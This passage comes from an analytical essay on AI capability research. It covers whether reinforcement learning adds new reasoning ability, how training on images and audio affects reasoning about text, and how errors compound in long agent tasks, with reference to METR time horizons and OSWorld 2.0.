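Du and colleagues then strengthened the first group of features in the base model. Its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2% when they required answers to be in the expected format, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Its accuracy changed much less when they ignored the format, so early training had mainly taught the model to present answers in a way the grading program could recognize. Du and colleagues estimate that adjusting these features recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

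They also took a related model and selected 29 grade-school problems that it got wrong before training and right afterwards. Even without that training, the base model solved on average 23.5% of them on a single attempt, 78% within eight attempts and all 29 within 64.

Longer training did improve the reasoning. When Du and colleagues trained the first model for another 2,000 steps, its accuracy ignoring format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they describe as a modest but genuine gain. However, the test with 64 attempts used a different model, so we can't tell from it whether the first model could also have produced the extra correct answers from the start, given enough attempts.

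Du and colleagues found another sign that reasoning is more than a matter of presentation. Removing a small set of features involved in arithmetic reasoning made the model much worse at mathematics, but adding the same features to the base model recovered little of the gain. They suggest that reasoning depends on a process the model has to keep up over many steps, and that a fixed adjustment can't add this process.

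### When training adds something new

It is hard to know what an ordinary base model has already learned, so some researchers invent tasks and control what they teach the model first. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10 that wraps round after 10, like the hours on a clock, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it had to work back from the result to the starting number.

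For instance, suppose numbers wrap round at 11, so 20 becomes 9. If someone adds 3 to a number, multiplies by 4 and gets 9, what was the number? Working backwards, we undo the multiplication to get 5, since 5 × 4 = 20, then subtract 3 to get 2. Working forwards from a known starting number is easier.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues first taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems of two to five steps by working forwards, backwards or both. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of six to nine steps. The version that had learned only to work forwards barely improved on these longer problems, from 57.0% to 58.3%. The version that had learned both methods improved from 47.0% to 95.7%, because it initially chose between them at random and then learned which one suited each kind of problem.

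Besides helping models choose between known methods, reinforcement learning made a known method work on harder problems, which is more than Yue and colleagues' results would lead us to expect. The model that could only work backwards improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on longer problems that suited its method, but it made no such progress when it practised on short ones. No model developed a method that it had not learned beforehand, and training taught the models to chain several problems together only if they had already seen examples with two.

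This last result conflicts with an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which a model that knew two operations learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation, arguing that the outcome depends on whether the model already has the necessary skills and whether it ever produces a complete solution during training.

Qu's task had two operations on a string of five digits. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added 3 to the first digit, so that 7 became 0. She taught small models each operation separately, gave some of them examples that combined the two, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The table shows the percentage of new combined problems that five of these models solved, before and after reinforcement learning. All five could perform each operation separately almost perfectly.

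| Model | Combined examples seen first | 1 attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | None | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2 → 86.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |

Success within 64 attempts often rose substantially, unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The gain was small only for the model in the last row, which could already solve most of the problems. Yue and colleagues may have seen little gain because their base models, too, could already solve most of the test problems that were feasible for them.

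In the second row, Gemma solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts before training, but solved about half of them afterward. Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems when given 64 attempts at each. Those rare successes were apparently enough for training to build on. The two Qwen models with the same preparation never improved.

Whether Gemma gained a new ability depends on how ability is defined. By Lv and colleagues' standard, it could already combine the operations before training, because its probability of doing so was above zero. But that probability was too low to be useful, so by a practical standard, training added the ability.

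Qu's framework needs more testing. Some models learned to use the second operation within combined problems but still failed at it when she tested it alone, so she could not show that measuring separate skills improves the predictions. Her models and tasks are also very simple.

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can expand what larger or more ordinary models can do. In the best-known example, ProRL, NVIDIA researchers concluded in 2025 that prolonged training expands a model's "reasoning boundaries". Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that continued training on difficult problems appears to produce new reasoning abilities, although their own experiments produced none. Qu also cites Bansal and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining and raised their success rate when the models were allowed many attempts at a problem.

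However, Du and colleagues cite an experiment in which even spurious rewards, which don't depend on correct answers, improved a model's accuracy. A model can't learn mathematics from such rewards, so the training must have brought out something it already had.

### From small models to leading ones

Most of these experiments are tiny by the standards of leading companies, which train far larger models for much longer and on many more kinds of problem. The largest model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and the others had between 1 and 8 billion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs took two or three hours on at most four processors. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model would eventually outperform its base model with more training.

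They also suggested that models might learn more if they could act repeatedly and see the results. In the mathematics experiments, a model wrote a complete solution and received feedback only on whether the final answer was right. A coding agent, by contrast, gets error messages containing information that was not in its pretraining data, so it can reach a correct solution that it would almost never write in a single attempt.

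Pass@k can also badly understate how much training helps with long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a base model has a 30% chance of getting each one right. Given eight attempts at any single step, it succeeds at least once about 94% of the time, but it completes the whole task only about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 60% of the time. By making the model more reliable at steps it could already do, training lets it do a task that was practically impossible before.

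Even on short tasks, a correct answer that turns up once in 64 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognize it. A program can pick it out for a coding problem with good tests. For a legal opinion, an expert might have to read all 64, which could take longer than writing one herself.

These points support the sufficiency view more than the continued-growth view. They show how training could make a model much more useful just by making familiar steps more reliable. They don't show that the model also gets better at tasks unlike those it practised. To test that, researchers would need to compare leading base models with their trained versions on unfamiliar tasks, but companies seldom release both.

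The comparison is also becoming harder to interpret. If a company adds a trained model's solutions to the pretraining data for its next model, the new base model will already contain some of the results of reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had a similar problem in one of their programming tests, where the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

### Training or longer thinking

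Reasoning models also score higher because they think for longer. In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to separate this effect from that of the training itself. In one comparison between a base model and its reasoning version, he found that training brought a notable improvement even when the chain of thought stayed the same length. But training also enabled the model to make good use of chains about 30 times longer, which accounted for much more of the total gain. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, longer chains add to the cost of every use.

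Ord then compared how quickly performance improves with more thinking and with more reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's results for o1 on a mathematics competition, 100 times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. On the charts' logarithmic scales, the line for training was about half as steep, so a developer would need twice as many tenfold increases in training to get the same improvement. Ten times more reinforcement learning is worth about three times more thinking, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

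Later models roughly fitted this rule. Ord assumed that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and found that o1 needed around three times as many tokens to match o3. The estimate is rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axes of its charts. It also covers models only up to GPT-5.

Ord concluded that longer thinking gives a model more time to solve a problem rather than making it more intelligent. This treats the gain from more time as separate from any gain in intelligence, but a base model usually can't make good use of a chain of thought 30 times longer until training has taught it how. A student who learns to check her work and abandon bad ideas will benefit more from an extra hour in an exam, and we would normally give her some credit for learning to do so. *Knowledge, reasoning, and superintelligence* proposed that fluid intelligence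 is how much a system improves by thinking. By that definition, training that lets a model benefit from longer thinking increases its fluid intelligence.

A further objection is that developers can turn long thinking into training data. Suppose a model needs 30,000 tokens to solve a problem and spends most of them on ideas that fail. The developer can remove the failed ideas and train the next model to reach the same solution in 1,000 tokens. That model can then spend 30,000 tokens on a harder problem, and its solution can help to train another model. The computation used for longer thinking would then partly go towards improving later models. AlphaProof already does something similar by training on the proofs it finds.

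This process needs a reliable way to identify good solutions. Where no program can check the answers, the developer might train the next model on reasoning that is persuasive but wrong. The process could also stop producing gains if the model keeps generating variations on solutions it has already learned. If it works, each new model should do better than the last even with the same amount of reasoning time.

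## What images, audio, video and screen use add

Developers can also train a model on images, sound and video. A model that can see is useful for more jobs, as Birch was once it could read photographs of damaged cars, but it may not reason any better. The clearest test is whether it improves at tasks that contain only text. If training on video made a model better at algebra or contract law, its general ability would have risen, but being able to read the same questions from photographs would only give it a new kind of input.

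### Joining two networks or training one

Most models that handle images use late fusion. Engineers take a finished language model and an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. They add a layer that converts those numbers into a form the language model can use, then train the combination on images and text. In early fusion, a single network receives both words and small patches of the image, with almost no parts reserved for either. Researchers call a model "native" if it learns from all its kinds of data from the start.

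A language model that learned to reason before it was trained on images should be able to apply that reasoning to them, but it may gain little from them. A native model uses the same parameters for text and images throughout training, so what it learns about space from images could improve its handling of text. The images could also take up capacity that text needs.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compares early and late fusion across 457 trained models. In both designs, prediction error fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.049, where C is the training computation, so ten times the computation cut the error by about 11%. Text-only models improve at almost the same rate. Early fusion did slightly better at small sizes, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. The models in this comparison were trained from scratch on images and text, so the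 results don't cover the common practice of adding images to a finished language model.

### When text, images and sound compete

Researchers also measure whether one kind of data makes a model better or worse at predicting another. They usually start from this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers choose the other constants to fit their results.

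After more than 250 training runs, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, proposed a formula for a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data:

L_both = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − S + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L₁ and L₂ are the errors of models trained on each kind separately, and S is the most that training on both kinds together can reduce the error. The last two terms represent competition between the two kinds, and their constants depend on the pair. In a small model, competition is larger than S, so two separate models would predict better. As the model and its data grow, competition shrinks until S is larger. Aghajanyan and colleagues called the point where the two are equal the "competition barrier".

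"Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models" predicts when a model crosses a barrier beyond which training on two types of data together gives a lower average error than training on each separately. For speech and text, it calculates that crossing the barrier with the least compute takes a model with about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, crossed it as predicted. However, because the formula averages the errors on speech and text, this result doesn't show that the model became better at text.

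Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, measured the effect in each direction. They ran 268 experiments on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks and use only a few of them for each token. For each kind of data m, their formula replaces the actual parameters and tokens with effective amounts:

N_eff = N × exp(c_m(1 − h_m))

D_eff = D_m × exp(Σ v_k→m h_k).

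Here h is a kind's share of the training tokens, c is its sensitivity to sharing the model's capacity, and v is the effect of another kind, k, on learning m. The sum covers all the other kinds. Negative values of c and v mean harm. This leaves out a further adjustment that reduces the value of repeated data.

| Kind of data the model is learning | Effect of adding text (v) | Effect of adding images (v) | Effect of adding audio (v) | Sensitivity to sharing capacity (c) |
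|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.56 | 0.15, unstable | −0.46 |
| Images | −0.58 | – | 0.13, unstable | −0.85 |
| Audio | −0.10 | −0.80 | – | −1.87 |

If a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens, making images about 9% of the total, the effective amount of text falls by about 5%, as if the developer had removed 50 billion text tokens. The effective number of parameters for text falls by about 4%. Audio had no clear effect on text or images. The figure for text's effect on images combines two tasks. Text helped the models understand images but made the models worse at generating images.

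The formulas give different predictions for much larger models. In Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula, competition fades as models and data grow while S stays the same, so any two kinds of data with a positive S will eventually help each other. In Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, a given share of images removes the same fraction of the effective text at every size. The error this causes shrinks as the model and its data grow, but images never start to help. Whether harm can turn into help is therefore built into each formula, which makes both weak evidence about leading models. Khandelwal and colleagues tested their formula on three new runs, and eight of its nine predictions were within 2.6% of the result, but the largest of those models had only 12.6 billion parameters.

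The harm to text may come from captions rather than the pictures themselves. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 520 billion text tokens, either alone or with about as many tokens of other data. A model also trained on video without accompanying text predicted web pages slightly better than the text-only model. The model trained on captioned images did worst, and Tong and colleagues suspect this is because captions differ in style from ordinary web text. Khandelwal and colleagues also used captioned images, so captions could explain the interference they found. On a less familiar collection of text, Tong and colleagues' mixed-data models compared less well with the text-only model than they did on web pages, which suggests that they generalize slightly less well.

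They found that the ideal ratio of image data to text rose with model size, which is another difficulty for large native models. In ordinary networks, which use all their parameters for every token, the ratio grew in proportion to N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. If the trend continued, a model with a trillion parameters would need 51 times as much image data relative to text as one with a billion. Mixture-of-experts models reduced this imbalance but did not remove it.

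The way developers combine the data matters as well as the amount. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained a small network on images of digits and recordings of people saying them. One task was to add a digit shown in an image to a digit spoken in a recording and give the last digit of the sum, so neither digit was useful without the other. The network did no better than chance until it had trained on about 2,900 different pairs and seen about 40,000 in total, counting repeats. Extra images or recordings on their own never helped with this task. If large models behave similarly, a huge archive of silent video could teach them about movement without teaching them to connect it with language.

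### Whether pictures improve reasoning about text

Prediction error is only a rough guide to reasoning, so Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, also tested their models on text benchmarks. They trained native models of six sizes on the same 250 billion text tokens, and gave some of them up to 75 billion more tokens from documents with images. Adding these documents hardly changed the average score on 16 text benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

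The exception was spatial reasoning, where models trained on images did better on written questions about mazes and maps, and their advantage grew with model size. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain this, because it did not raise the overall average similarly. But the largest model tested used only 3 billion parameters per token, so leading models might benefit more, or in more areas.

Images also had a cost. Wu and colleagues estimated how much total computation a model would need to predict text as well as a text-only model:

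required computation = (1 + r) × Γ × C₀.

C₀ is the text-only model's computation, r is the number of image-data tokens per text token, and Γ is a factor estimated from the results. With r = 0.3, Γ was about 0.9, so matching the text-only model took 17% more computation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for signs that ten models used visual information when answering written questions. For each model, they averaged the internal representations of text and of images, and used the difference between the two averages to define a direction, v. They then removed some or all of that direction from the model's internal state, h, as it answered. Removing all of it replaces h with h − (h·v)v.

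In Chameleon-7B, this change lowered accuracy at following written navigation instructions by 27.6 percentage points but slightly raised accuracy on logical expressions. It had almost no effect on navigation in LLaMA-7B, a comparable model without image training. But text-only versions of Qwen, another model family, already relied on a similar direction, and training on images strengthened it. Some of this spatial structure can therefore come from text alone.

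This is good evidence that the models use what they learned from pictures, but not that they reason better because of it. Someone who learned arithmetic on an abacus may struggle without one, even if she would have learned just as well with pencil and paper. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that image training created a new ability.

There is more evidence of transfer in the other direction, from text to images and sound. *Magistral* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on text alone, applied to models that could already process images, improved results by 5% on MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images, and by 12% on a harder version. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), training on text improved joint reasoning about sound and video more than training on sound and video did, and used less computation. A little audio-visual training afterwards restored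 the models' perception.

*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) helps explain this pattern. Its tests presented the same information as a diagram and as a written description to distinguish errors of perception from errors of reasoning. When a model already had strong training on text, reinforcement learning with images mainly improved its perception. So far, new modalities seem to widen what a model can reason about much more than they improve its reasoning, except on spatial problems.

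### Video models and mazes

Video models may offer a route to general ability that does not start from language. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 on tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. It could pick out objects, detect edges, edit images and simulate tool use. It could also solve some mazes and symmetry puzzles, which the team called "early forms of visual reasoning". They argued that video models might become general-purpose systems for vision, as language models did for text.

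Tong and colleagues' work gives this idea some support. They trained models to predict what a robot would see after it moved, then used the predictions to plan routes. Performance was already competitive with only 1% of the training data from robot navigation, so most of the necessary skill seems to have come from general data.

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) introduced a benchmark, MME-CoF, to test the claim more systematically, and noted that researchers had rarely explored reasoning in video models. A model can encounter a task in its data without being explicitly trained on it, which complicates such tests. Many online videos show people solving mazes, so success on an ordinary maze doesn't rule out Ruthenis's account, in which models do well only on problems similar to ones they have already seen. A maze with unfamiliar rules would be a better test.

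Video models' abilities are also easy to overestimate. The models learn to produce plausible frames, so a video of a maze being solved may show the marker reaching the exit by passing through a wall. If researchers generate ten videos and count only the best one, they are measuring something like pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, rather than how reliably the model gets it right. Even a model that solves mazes reliably might be no better at planning a budget. The case for general ability would be stronger if training on video also improved tasks unrelated to space or movement.

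### Screen use and OSWorld 2.0

An agent that can read a screen can use software designed for people by clicking and typing. This depends on both perception and the ability to carry out long sequences of actions. If the agent misreads an invoice at the start, the error may carry through the rest of the job.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 complete professional workflows, whereas the tasks in the first OSWorld were mostly short and narrow. An agent may have to move between several applications, operate specialized software and work from realistic files. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

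When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September. The two scores aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, and the same agent could produce both. Suppose each task has five equally weighted checks, and an agent has an independent 73% chance of passing each one. Its average partial score will be 73%, but it will pass all five checks on only 21% of tasks (0.73⁵).

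Checks on real tasks are not independent, and GPT-6 Astra may well have finished far more than a fifth of the tasks. With a partial score of 72.6%, its full-completion rate could be anywhere from zero to 72.6%. To measure the improvement, we would need full-completion scores for both agents under the same conditions.

Those conditions include the tools agents may use. The main official baselines typically only click and type. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system from August that could also run commands and scripts. One command can rename 200 files, which would otherwise take hundreds of clicks, so a higher score with commands may come from better programming rather than better use of the screen. The system's results include both full and partial scores, which prevents confusion between them.

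Even a full-completion score doesn't show why an agent failed. It may have misread the screen, or read it correctly but lost track of the task. Researchers could tell these causes apart by giving agents the same workflows with an accurate written description of each screen. If the agents still failed, better vision alone would not fix the problem.

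## Whether action chains can lengthen without a smarter model

An agent that reads every screen correctly can still fail at a long task, because each extra step gives it another chance to make a mistake. Developers might therefore lengthen action chains by making mistakes rarer on ordinary steps, even if the agent gets no better at unfamiliar problems. But long tasks may also require skills that no single step does, such as choosing a sensible plan, in which case making each step more reliable will help only up to a point.

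### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on earlier steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. To find how long a chain it can complete with probability s, we set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability |
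|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

When accuracy per step is high, the number of steps an agent can take with a 50% chance of making no mistakes is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain. Someone chatting with a model would hardly notice an improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, but an agent processing insurance claims could complete about ten times as many steps before it was more likely than not to have made a mistake.

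*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that single-step tests can make progress look slower than it is. For the number of steps an agent can complete half the time to double from 1 to 2, then 4, 8 and 16, its accuracy on each step must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Each doubling takes a smaller gain than the last, so scores on a single-step test would seem to level off while the length of work the agent could finish kept growing exponentially.

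Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything in the outside world, one by renaming an account and the other by sending a message to the wrong person. A long chain can also result from repeated failures, which can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. More importantly, the formula assumes that an agent's accuracy stays constant and that it never repairs a mistake.

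### Following a plan that someone else has made

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the correct total is 12 after "apple" and 7 after "chair".

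The first tests used models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model's chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably longer than smaller ones, although extra knowledge was no help in the task.

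The models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to control how many past answers were wrong. Even when every past answer was right, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long correct record almost perfectly, but they too did worse when it contained mistakes. One plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

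Reasoning models didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or they may have approached each turn afresh because the software had removed their earlier chains of thought. Deleting old turns helped ordinary models too, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

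Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one turn. Each model was given many words at once, and its score was the largest number of words it could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models could not add more than six. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176.

These results are good evidence for the sufficiency view, because post-training and inference compute greatly lengthened a chain of steps that the models could already do. But larger base models helped too, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining can stall without slowing progress. Adding numbers is also an artificial task, with no choice between actions and no credit for correcting a mistake. Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks. But they found that errors also led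 to further errors in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop online.

### The half-life of an agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its success rate then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance:

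P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work therefore has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The constant-failure-rate model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as a hint that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly than the model predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours.

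Claude Opus 4.5 fitted Ord's model much less well. METR (2026) estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the older set of tasks, for which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, only 0.09 times the 50% horizon.

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a newer analysis that used a more flexible curve:

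P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ).

The parameter λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The analysis estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which explains much, but not all, of the gap for Opus 4.5. Ord was puzzled because the estimate of k for that model was similar to those for other models.

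### What may cause the gap between 50% and 80%

An agent's failure rate can seem to fall during a task even when it is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but its 80% horizon across the whole set is about 7 minutes and its 50% horizon about 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.16. The difficult tasks, those with the 10-minute half-life, account for most of the early failures, so the successes on longer tasks come mainly from the easy ones.

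METR's data contain large differences of this kind. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that an AI's repeated attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if success had depended only on the task's length and independent luck.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used repeated attempts to distinguish between the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within a task, succeeding at it twice should be as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate falls as the task goes on, succeeding twice should be harder, because the second attempt repeats the risky beginning, while the longer task adds only a safer later part. Zhao found no clear evidence of falling rates for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, failure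 rates seemed to rise as a task went on.

That result depends on strong assumptions, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In the newer data, when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The pattern could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time does. Researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to decide between these explanations.

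METR's method may cause some of the gap. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, so better results on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% figure. The older task set also had few tasks near the crossing point. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 in the relevant range and argued that success on the longest tasks had raised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. METR's 95% confidence interval for that horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

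The 80% figure is no more certain. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) modelled variation between tasks explicitly and got an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes for what seems to be the same model on the newer tasks. METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model gave figures about twice METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that the two analyses differed because many task lengths are rough estimates. People had timed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks.

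How developers could close the gap depends on its cause. If an agent makes random mistakes, it can try again, or a second agent can check its work. If it fails at certain tasks every time, it lacks a skill they require, and more attempts won't help. The high share of unanimous results suggests that such consistent failures are common.

Employers often need far more than 80% reliability, and time horizons at those levels are much more uncertain. If a model's 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, its 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes under a constant failure rate, but about 15 seconds under Ord's later curve with a k of 0.6. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require around 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

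### Noticing and repairing mistakes

An agent can also complete longer chains by repairing its mistakes. If it gets each step right with probability p and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, the rate of lasting mistakes per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that is 99% accurate per step and repairs nine in ten mistakes has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, the same as one that is 99.9% accurate and repairs none.

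*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. People marked the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

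These numbers are inconsistent with the formula's assumption of independent errors, but they don't prove that one mistake causes the next, because a hard task will produce clusters of mistakes even if none causes another. Sinha and colleagues' experiment, in which they inserted errors, is better evidence of a causal effect, though it used a much simpler task.

Agents' recovery from mistakes seemed to depend heavily on feedback. Without a visible error, they caught the first mistake in only about one run in seven. In software engineering, agents failed to notice the first mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of the tasks because a failing test or an error message often exposed the problem. In the computer-use tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. The tasks differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole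 difference.

Agents can get better at correcting their mistakes without greater general ability when a program can report what went wrong. A company can write more tests, or train its model to respond to them. Agents had already improved at this by early 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) examined transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much more often instead of repeating what had failed.

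Action chains are harder to lengthen when nothing outside the model checks its work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that asking a model to correct itself without feedback doesn't reliably improve its reasoning and can make it worse. The survey also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which they are especially bad at finding. If that is right, a more capable model might not be much better at correcting itself.

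A separate checker can help agents complete more tasks. Rahman and colleagues trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to find mistakes in agents' runs. It was better at locating the first mistake than much larger general models, the best of which did so in fewer than a third of runs. When the small model chose the most promising of several attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. Narrow training clearly achieved something here that greater general ability had not, although choosing among attempts only helps if at least one is right.

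Checking also gets harder as chains lengthen. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs.

### Memory, tools and several agents

A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long jobs need a way to store and retrieve information. Software can store it without a better model, but deciding what to keep is harder. In the adding task, only the latest total and the dictionary matter, so the agent can safely delete everything else. An agent handling a disputed insurance claim for three weeks would have to judge which remarks in the first phone call might matter later. Practice on many similar claims could teach it to do this, but an unusual claim would require more general judgement.

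Tools can shorten a chain by replacing many steps with one. An agent that makes 60 additions, each with 99% accuracy, gets the right total 55% of the time. If it writes a short program instead, it only has to get the program right. This takes programming skill, which developers can train directly, and it works only for the parts of a job that someone could write as a program.

Several agents can reduce errors by voting. If three agents each err on 1% of steps, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on about 0.03%. The length of chain that can be completed half the time grows from 69 steps with one agent to about 2,300 with three. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Its system divided the solution into minimal subtasks, had agents vote on each one and flagged suspect answers.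 It completed more than a million steps without an error.

The Towers of Hanoi is a favorable test because it has a known method and each move is easy to state separately. Voting works much less well when agents tend to make the same mistake, so the system also had to flag suspect answers. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, majority voting lengthened chains only slightly, while longer thinking by a single model lengthened them a great deal.

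Longer thinking requires suitable training, as Ord found, but not a larger base model. Thinking longer can compensate for weak general ability on problems where the model can make progress. On other problems, the agent may just use up its budget, as one agent did in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

### Planning and judgement

All these methods work best when somebody has already divided the job into suitable steps. Critics object that dividing the job is the difficult part. Suppose an agent has to replace an insurer's claims software. It might write every function correctly and pass every test, then discover after two months that its database structure can't handle claims involving two policies, a flaw that no test of an individual step would have revealed.

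There is good evidence that such errors matter. Rahman and colleagues found that the most common type of mistake was choosing a high-level strategy that could not solve the task, and that 46% of first mistakes were in reasoning or planning. The exact ranking is uncertain because the AI judges that classified the mistakes often disagreed about the finer categories. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) argues that length magnifies planning errors because later steps depend on earlier ones and the agent has fewer and fewer ways to recover.

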